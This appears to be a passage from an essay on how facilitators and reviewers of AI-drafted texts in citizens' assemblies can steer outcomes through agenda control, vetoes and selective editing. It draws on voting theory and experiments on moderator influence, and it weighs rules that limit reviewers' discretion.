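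A late veto affects what people do before anyone uses it. Suppose the reviewer who wants £1 may cancel the group's decision after the plenary. The residents would like £5, but they know the reviewer will accept no more than £2, so they settle for that. They do this to avoid a veto, though an observer might think they respect the reviewer's expertise. The veto has no effect if the reviewer wants £9, because that reviewer would rather have £5 than nothing.

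Facilitators rarely have a formal veto at the end, but someone often tidies the wording after the last session. If that person can change the substance, the group's amendments are provisional.

### When majorities go round in circles

The right to amend brings the charge back to £5 because the residents disagree only about the amount. If they also have to decide how to spend the money, there may be no option that beats all the others.

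Suppose twelve residents have accepted a charge and are considering three AI drafts on how to spend the money:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Night buses | Cheaper bus fares | Cycle lanes |
| 4 | Cheaper bus fares | Cycle lanes | Night buses |
| 4 | Cycle lanes | Night buses | Cheaper bus fares |

Night buses beat cheaper fares by eight votes to four. Cheaper fares beat cycle lanes, and cycle lanes beat night buses, by the same margin. Whichever option the group chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer another.

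Two of the drafts are about buses, so a reviewer might reasonably treat them as duplicates and keep only one. Cycle lanes lose if the reviewer keeps cheaper fares, but win if the reviewer keeps night buses. The reviewer therefore decides whether the money goes to buses or bicycles, even if they only meant to shorten the list. If the reviewer dropped cycle lanes instead, night buses would win over cheaper fares.

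If the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. Ranking all three at once produces a tie, because the majorities are equally large. But the tie lets members see that they are in a cycle, which they can't see if a reviewer has removed one of the options.

Scholars knew of examples of these cycles for almost 200 years but treated them as a curiosity, according to *Richard Drummond McKelvey* (Palfrey, 2005), a memoir of the political scientist. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) then showed that cycles are the normal case when options differ in two or more ways, such as the amount of a charge and the use of the money. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider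 range of preferences. In such cases, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other.

The series can even end at something that everyone likes less than the starting point. Add a fourth option, cheaper fares on weekdays only, which each of the twelve residents ranks just below cheaper fares all week. The group starts with cheaper fares all week and votes three times:

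1. Night buses beat cheaper fares all week.
2. Cycle lanes beat night buses.
3. Cheaper fares on weekdays beat cycle lanes.

Each vote is eight to four, and the group ends up with weekday fares even though all twelve residents prefer the all-week version. If any member could still propose an amendment, the group would vote unanimously to switch to the all-week version.

An agenda setter needs a lot of freedom to do this. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that McKelvey's setter knows everyone's preferences and can put any number of options to the vote in any order. The voters also have to support whichever option they prefer in each vote, even if the difference is tiny and that choice will lead to a worse outcome.

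If the rules put the status quo in the last vote, a proposal has to beat it to win. The setter then can't do better with a series of votes than with a single offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Feld and colleagues also show that majority voting usually pulls outcomes towards the centre of the voters' opinions. To move away from the centre, a setter may need either an impractically long series of votes or proposals that jump wildly from one side to the other.

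Voters who know the order in advance can also protect themselves. The four residents who like cycle lanes best could foresee that cycle lanes would lose to weekday fares in the third vote. If they voted for night buses in the second vote, night buses would go on to win. But this takes some calculation, and *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argues that the setter regains influence even over voters who plan ahead under the more varied agendas that legislatures use in practice.

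When an assembly votes only once or twice on a handful of options, nobody can make a long series of proposals. A more realistic danger is that someone removes an option as a "duplicate", because that takes only one decision before voting starts.

### How well facilitators fit the models

Romer and Rosenthal's official wants to spend as much as possible, while facilitators are supposed to have no preferred outcome on the group's subject. Members of a review panel usually have one, because they will also vote on the question. A facilitator may have other goals, such as finishing on time or giving the city a recommendation it is likely to adopt. If city officials have hinted that they favour £8, a facilitator who wants the recommendation to succeed may send £8 without personally wanting it.

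The models also assume that the setter knows how everyone will vote. A facilitator who has listened to a group for two days may know this better than an official who faces thousands of voters. A trial vote or an AI system's predicted rankings would add to that knowledge. Pushing for a high charge is risky without that knowledge. If the reviewer in the road charge example sends £11, only two residents support it and the charge stays at £0. A reviewer who isn't sure of the highest charge that would pass has a reason to send something nearer to £5.

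Most assemblies have a less definite status quo than a school budget vote, where the law sets what happens if the proposal fails. An assembly's recommendations are often only advice, so if members reject a road charge, the city may introduce one anyway. If the residents expected a £6 charge after recommending nothing, four of the five would vote against £9. Members can also hold out for a better draft if they expect a new one the next day, whereas Romer and Rosenthal's voters get only one vote.

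Finally, the models treat preferences as fixed, although people come to an assembly partly to reconsider their opinions. Discussion may bring people closer to agreement without reducing the reviewer's power. Suppose the five residents now want £4, £5, £5, £5 and £6 after talking. If their only choice is between a draft of £9 and £0, £9 still wins, by four votes to one instead of three to two, even though nobody wants more than £6.

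For these reasons, the models are better at showing what a procedure allows than at predicting what facilitators will do. Measuring how often reviewers use their power, and how far they move a group, requires experiments on agenda setters and moderators.

### Leaning without a strategy

The models matter even when a reviewer means well. Romer and Rosenthal note that their agenda setter might be a school superintendent who sincerely believes that more spending is good for the community. Voters would face the same choice if the superintendent wanted a bigger office.

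In the road charge example, one facilitator might choose the £8 draft to raise the charge. Another, with no opinion on the amount, might choose it because it gives the clearest reasons. In both cases, the residents can only choose between £8 and nothing. The second facilitator may also be passing on a bias in the AI system, if the system writes more persuasively about high charges.

Unintended leanings can be hard to see in a reviewer's record. Suppose two reviewers each check 40 drafts, of which 20 would restrict driving and 20 would not:

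| Reviewer | Rejects among restrictive drafts | Rejects among other drafts | The group receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 restrictive, 16 other |
| Unintended leaning | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 restrictive, 18 other |

Each reviewer rejects eight drafts. The second reviewer may have a defensible reason for each rejection, for example that a restrictive draft "needs more detail", and may not notice that they ask for detail more often from one side. The group can't notice this either, because it sees only the 32 drafts that got through.

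Strategic and sincere reviewers differ mainly in how they react to evidence. A sincere reviewer who sees the count of six against two may well start judging both kinds of draft by the same standard, while a strategic one has a reason to keep the same pattern and write more convincing excuses for it.

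## Evidence that facilitators sway groups, and limits on their discretion

Charles Plott, an economist, and Michael Levine, a lawyer, belonged to a large flying club that had to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. They designed the meeting's agenda to lead the club to the kind of fleet they wanted, and it worked. They described the case in 1977 and followed it up in the laboratory in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978).

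The order of the questions can be enough to change a result. In the earlier example of five residents, two want a plain road charge, one wants an exemption for disabled drivers, and two want to wait for night buses. The version with the exemption would beat either of the others by three votes to two. Now suppose the chair lets the group narrow the options down in two steps, and each resident votes to keep whichever side includes their favourite:

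- The chair first asks, "A charge now, or wait for the buses?" Waiting loses by three to two, and the exemption then beats the plain charge by three to two.
- The chair first asks, "The exemption, or one of the other two?" The exemption loses by four to one, and the plain charge then beats waiting by three to two.

The second chair gets rid of the compromise in the first round, because only one resident likes it best.

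Researchers can't tell from a single meeting what the flying club would have chosen under a different agenda, but in a laboratory they can give different agendas to committees with the same preferences. Plott and Levine concluded that a group's decision can be controlled through the agenda alone "within a range of circumstances", but they did not yet know how wide that range was.

### Three short statements in a Yale classroom

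Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested something closer to a facilitator's job. In 2007, the 107 students on an introductory politics course at Yale voted on their coursework without knowing they were in an experiment. The result was binding on the whole class.

The students first stated their preferences in a confidential survey. They then met in 24 groups of four to six, each moderated by a graduate student. They spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, then voted by secret ballot. They did the same for exams, choosing between a single final on the whole course and a midterm plus a final.

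Each moderator read out a scripted statement at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion. In some discussions, chosen at random, the statements argued for one option, and the moderator also nodded or shook their head as students spoke. In the others, the statements were neutral.

| Discussion | Support for the less popular option with a neutral moderator | Change when the moderator argued for it | Change when the moderator argued against it |
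|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 17% | +20.5 points | −14 points |
| Exams | 6% | +19.8 points | −6 points |

For exams, the researchers counted three indifferent students as supporters of the less popular option, though counting them the other way did not change the conclusion.

Twenty points is about one extra vote in each group of four or five. It would not have changed the majority on either question, because the students already mostly agreed, but it could decide a closer vote. A shift of about seven points would have reversed the Irish assembly's 50-to-39 vote on whether to replace or delete the constitutional article on abortion.

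The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The regressions give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4 to 38 points for the first discussion and 5 to 33 for the second. These ranges are probably too narrow. Students in the same group heard the same moderator and arguments, so the 107 students provided less information than 107 independent students would have. Spada and Vreeland nevertheless treated them as independent, on the grounds that the groups were formed by chance. The first discussion may also have influenced the results of the second.

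The moderators both endorsed an option and gave reasons for it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The reasons may have persuaded students, much as a classmate's might have, or students may have deferred to the person in charge. Spada and Vreeland cite a later laboratory experiment by Park, in which moderators with more expertise had more influence. That suggests deference plays some part, although experts may also sound more convincing.

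Real moderators could well have more influence than those in the study. The ones who had to argue for an option told the researchers that they felt "paralyzed by the script". In Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city known for letting residents help decide its budget, one of the researchers had seen some moderators interrupt, shout, threaten participants and manipulate the agenda. On the other hand, the study's participants were students, who may be easier to persuade than older people.

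A formally neutral speaking rule also affected votes. Some groups had to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice, for at most one minute at a time. In the first discussion, this raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, regardless of what the moderator said. It had no significant effect in the second, where there were hardly any students in the minority to protect. Facilitators may therefore affect the vote on a draft by choosing how a group discusses it, even if they say and write nothing about its subject.

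### Facilitators who keep their views to themselves

The Yale moderators' opinions were scripted, whereas Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied leaders with their own opinions, in a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. According to Spada and Vreeland, the organisers picked the discussion leaders at random from a pool of officials and civil society figures, and some led more than one group. If groups of different people reach similar conclusions under the same leader, the leader is a likely reason. Differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

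Chance contributes to any figure of this kind. If ten leaders each ran two groups and had no influence, knowing who led a group would still seem to explain 47% of the variation, on average. The proportion falls as each leader runs more groups. The direction of the changes is better evidence of influence, because opinions moved towards the leaders' own views. Humphreys and colleagues recorded those views a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced the leaders instead. The researchers thought this unlikely, because leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

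Experiments with more restrained facilitators have found much less influence. Farrar and colleagues (2009) ran three experiments on group discussion in the United States, and in two of them randomly told moderators to be active or passive. Unlike the moderators at Yale, these moderators did not express their views. The instructions made no difference to participants' opinions, according to *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Other participants had little influence either, as the group's opinion affected individuals' opinions on only 4 of 34 questions.

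In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss what the country should do with its natural gas. The discussions changed some opinions, for example by increasing support for independent oversight of the revenue, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators were responsible.

These results are compatible if facilitators influence groups mainly by expressing opinions. A facilitator can run a lively discussion, invite quiet people to speak and stop interruptions without revealing what they think of road charges. But a facilitator who edits an AI draft can't avoid influencing its content, because adding or leaving out the night buses affects the text that people vote on. The experiments by Farrar and colleagues are therefore reassuring about facilitators running discussions, but not about the same people reviewing drafts.

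Finland's Citizens' Parliament, which compared human moderators with software, met over two weekends in November 2023, according to the official report, *Kansalaisparlamentin raportti*. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that the 671 participants were randomly assigned to meet face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on an online platform with automated moderation. They discussed drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten. The researchers predicted that opinions would change equally in all three settings. The project leader, Kaisa Herne, calls automated moderation viable and considerably cheaper in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, a report by Sitra, one of the funders.

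That is a judgement about practicality. Even if average opinion changed by the same amount with human moderators as with software, that would not show that the human moderators are neutral. Suppose ten moderators each move their group by 10 points, five towards a road charge and five away from it. The average across the ten groups doesn't change, so the comparison with software shows no difference, yet every group's result depended on who its moderator was. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether results varied more among human-moderated groups than among software-moderated ones.

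### Reviewers who bring their own preferences to AI output

None of these moderators reviewed anything written by AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which people did have to decide what to do with AI advice. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, to test whether human oversight of AI prevents discrimination. EU law requires such oversight in high-stakes decisions partly for that purpose.

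Researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained AI systems to predict how well each person did. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality among other details, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality. Each professional stated which kinds of applicants they preferred, then made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from a generic system, some from a fair one, and some had none. The professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well.

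Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI had this effect even though the researchers had warned the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant chose that kind more often, and the size of this effect was the same with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

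Gaudeul and colleagues rightly conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but the comparison with people who had no AI suggests they did what they would have done without it. For an assembly, this means that a better drafting system may reduce the AI's slant, but organisers shouldn't expect it to reduce the reviewer's. In its own account of the study, the Commission says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

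The comparison is imperfect because the professionals chose between strangers on a screen, with no group that could object, while a facilitator has met the people whose views are at stake and may have to explain an edit to them. But rewriting a paragraph leaves more room for personal preferences than choosing one of two applicants.

In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The researchers also suggest that someone should review the overrides for bias. This is hard in an assembly because there may be too few drafts to distinguish bias from chance. The reviewer described in the previous section rejected 6 of 20 drafts that would restrict driving and 2 of 20 others. An unbiased reviewer who rejected eight of those 40 drafts would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time by chance. With three times as many drafts and the same rejection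 rates (18 of 60 against 6 of 60), that probability falls to about 1%.

Even a clear difference might only mean that the restrictive drafts were worse. Organisers can settle this with seeded tests that plant the same fault in drafts on both sides. For example, they could remove one reason from a draft in favour of the charge and one from a draft against it. A reviewer who consistently notices the omission on one side but not the other leans one way.

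### Which limits remove which powers

Organisers can limit what reviewers may do, so that the outcome depends less on who they are. Researchers don't seem to have compared such limits in a real assembly, so the costs in this table are deductions from how each rule works:

| Limit | Power it removes | Power that remains | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection only for listed reasons | Blocking a sound draft because of what it recommends | Applying the list more strictly to some drafts than others | Faults that aren't on the list get through |
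| Edits tied to a participant's words | Adding the reviewer's own ideas | Choosing which remarks to add | Faults of order and tone are harder to fix |
| Original draft shown beside the edit | Changing a draft without the group knowing | Persuading the group that the edit is right | Small, if members have time to read both |
| Reviewers drawn by lot and rotated | Volunteering to control a subject, and keeping control of it | Steering whichever drafts arrive | Reviewers get less practice |
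| The group may restore or amend drafts | Having the final word | Deciding what members see first | Reviewers may check less carefully |

#### Listed reasons

A list for an assembly could allow a reviewer to reject a draft if it:

- attributes a view to participants that nobody expressed
- leaves out a reason or condition that at least two people gave
- gives the wrong number of people for a position
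- describes a view in words that the people who hold it reject.

Without the words "at least two people", the second reason would apply to nearly every draft, because any summary leaves something out. The reviewer could then use it to reject any draft they disliked.

Suppose there are 20 drafts for the road charge and 20 against it, and 30% of each set have a fault on the list. A reviewer who opposes the charge can reject six drafts in favour of it, each for a genuine fault, and ignore the same faults in the drafts against it. If the list is so strict that 80% of drafts break it, the same reviewer can reject 16. A stricter list therefore catches more slant but also gives a biased reviewer more opportunities to reject drafts selectively. Requiring reviewers to fill in the list for every draft, including the ones they approve, can reduce this problem because someone else can then look for faults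 they ignored.

A short list has the opposite weakness, which is that it misses some kinds of slant. A reviewer who could catch 80% of slanted drafts will catch only 60% if the list covers three-quarters of the kinds of slant that occur. The list above, for instance, omits drafts that put every objection at the end. Reviewers should be able to comment on a fault that isn't listed, even if they can't reject the draft because of it, so that the group can decide whether it matters.

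#### Edits tied to participants' words

Under this rule, a reviewer who adds a sentence has to point to the remark it came from. That prevents a facilitator from adding a proposal nobody made, such as a £9 charge when all the residents talked about £5. But it doesn't stop the facilitator from adding the exemption for disabled drivers and leaving out the night buses, because both edits have a source.

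Organisers could close this gap with a second rule requiring a reviewer who restores an omitted point to restore every other omitted point that at least as many people raised. Two residents asked for the exemption and three mentioned the buses, so a facilitator who adds the exemption would have to add the buses too. The drafts would get longer, and the rule would require a count of how many people made each point, which a coverage table already contains.

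Deletions need a different rule. If a draft calls the charge "a fair contribution from drivers" and nobody used those words, the reviewer has no remark to cite for removing them. The fact that nobody said them should be enough reason to delete them.

The main drawback is that a reviewer who must search a transcript before making any edit may leave the draft alone to avoid the effort, as the emissions experiment suggests. It would help to let reviewers mark a suspected omission first and have somebody else look for the remark.

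#### The original beside the edit

If members can see both versions, a reviewer can't make a change secretly, but members may still accept a biased change they can see. The Yale moderators gave their opinions openly, and students still moved towards those opinions.

Showing members both the AI draft and the edited version will not reveal a topic missing from both, such as night buses. A rejected draft has no edited version, so organisers would have to publish it separately with the reason for the rejection. Otherwise, a reviewer could hide a change by rejecting the draft instead of editing it.

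Reading six options of 150 words each a second time adds 900 words, or about three and a half minutes per member at 250 words a minute. For 100 members, that totals six hours, compared with about 15 hours for one round of the review described earlier. Marking the changes in a single text would take less time, provided that members can still read the original when a change looks important.

#### Reviewers drawn by lot

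Drawing lots keeps the people with the strongest opinions from volunteering for the drafts they care about most. It can't keep them out altogether. Suppose 10 of an assembly's 100 members would steer the drafts if they could, and organisers draw a panel of five:

| | One panel for all four rounds | A new panel each round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one round has a steering member | 42% | 90% |
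| Chance that every round has one | 42% | 2% |

Rotation makes it more likely that somebody will try to steer at some point, but much less likely that anyone can do so throughout. With or without rotation, an average of 1.7 of the four rounds have a steering member. If a proposal passes through several rounds, later panels can correct the effects of earlier steering. If each round deals with a different subject, rotation only spreads the damage across subjects.

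How the panel decides matters as much as how organisers choose it. The chance that steering members form a majority of a panel of five is below 1%, so they could rarely win a majority vote. But a panel that decides by majority misses more slant, which is why an earlier section suggested letting any one member send a draft back. Under that rule, a single steering member can hold up a draft.

Organisers can avoid giving anyone a veto by sending objections to the group along with the draft. A reviewer's objection could appear as a note, such as "One reviewer thinks this leaves out the night buses." The group still learns about a fault that only one reviewer noticed, and a reviewer who simply dislikes road charges can't keep them off the ballot. The group will spend some time on bad objections, and an obviously wrong draft, such as a summary of a different discussion, should still go back without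 a vote.

Rotation increases training time. The test described earlier, with ten slanted and ten sound drafts, takes each reviewer four hours, so one panel of five needs 20 hours in total and four panels need 80. Each panel would also stop just as its members were getting used to the work. A compromise is to replace one or two members at a time, so that the others can show new reviewers what to look for.

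#### The group's right to restore and amend

The voting models in the previous section show why a group needs to be able to bring back a rejected draft as well as amend an approved one, but they don't settle how many members should have to support a change. If restoring an omitted reason takes a majority, the three opponents of the road charge may never get the night buses back into the text. The other nine could vote against restoring them just because they want a shorter statement or worry about weakening their case.

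A group could use two thresholds. Three of the twelve residents might be enough to restore a reason somebody gave in the discussion, while changing the recommendation would need a majority. A minority could then make sure the text includes its reasons. The lower threshold should apply only to points people actually made, or any three members could add new arguments at the last minute.

Members' right to amend may also make reviewers less careful, if they assume that the group will catch whatever they miss. Members may assume the same about the reviewers. Pairs in the flight simulator did no better than people working alone. Organisers can reduce the risk by telling members exactly what the reviewers checked. Telling them "The reviewers compared this option with 20 of your 100 contributions" gives them a much better reason to look for omissions than "Trained facilitators have reviewed this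 option".

### Facilitators or a panel of participants

Facilitators are more skilled than participants at drawing out a quiet person's point and summarising it without adding to it. But their standing can make the group more likely to accept their version, as Park's results on expertise suggest. Participants have less experience of writing for a group, though they can learn to do it with support. In the bilingual Finnish municipality of Korsholm, a citizens' jury wrote a statement to help other residents decide how to vote in a referendum. University of Turku's *Information Produced by Citizens' Jury was Perceived as Reliable* reports that the jurors found the process fair and inclusive and thought the moderators were impartial.

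The jurors' opinion of the moderators is encouraging but doesn't prove that the moderators had no influence, since most people who used the slanted writing assistants also called the suggestions balanced.

Participants have a more obvious stake in the outcome than facilitators, because they will vote on the options they review and some of them will pay the road charge. Facilitators don't vote, but they usually work for the organisers or for a company that wants to run the next assembly too. The hiring and lending professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Facilitators might do the same even if they have no opinion on road charges, for example by softening a recommendation that would embarrass the city council.

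A panel can balance its members' interests by including people from both sides, but this is harder with facilitators because they may all work for the same client. If a council is paying the facilitators, adding a second one from the same firm does little to protect a draft that criticises the council. An assembly should at least have participants review the drafts in which the organisers or the council have an interest.

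Facilitators are easier than participants to hold accountable over time, because organisers can test them, keep records of their decisions and stop hiring those who do badly. A facilitator who reviews 40 drafts at each of three assemblies leaves a record of 120 reviews, enough for organisers to notice a large difference in how they treat the two sides. A participant who reviews drafts for one weekend leaves far too few for this. Participants are accountable more immediately, because they have to sit down again with the people whose words they changed. This works best in small groups, where members know who was on the panel and can ask about an edit in person.

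An assembly could split the review between facilitators and a panel of participants drawn by lot. Facilitators would edit the drafts but could not reject them. The panel would check the edits against the transcripts and could attach objections, but could not rewrite anything. Someone who wanted to quietly remove a point from a draft, such as a request for night buses, would then need the facilitator's help and the whole panel's silence. This safeguard would depend on the panel having its own access to the transcripts. If the facilitator chose which extracts the panel read, the panel could approve every edit in good faith without learning that anyone had mentioned night buses.
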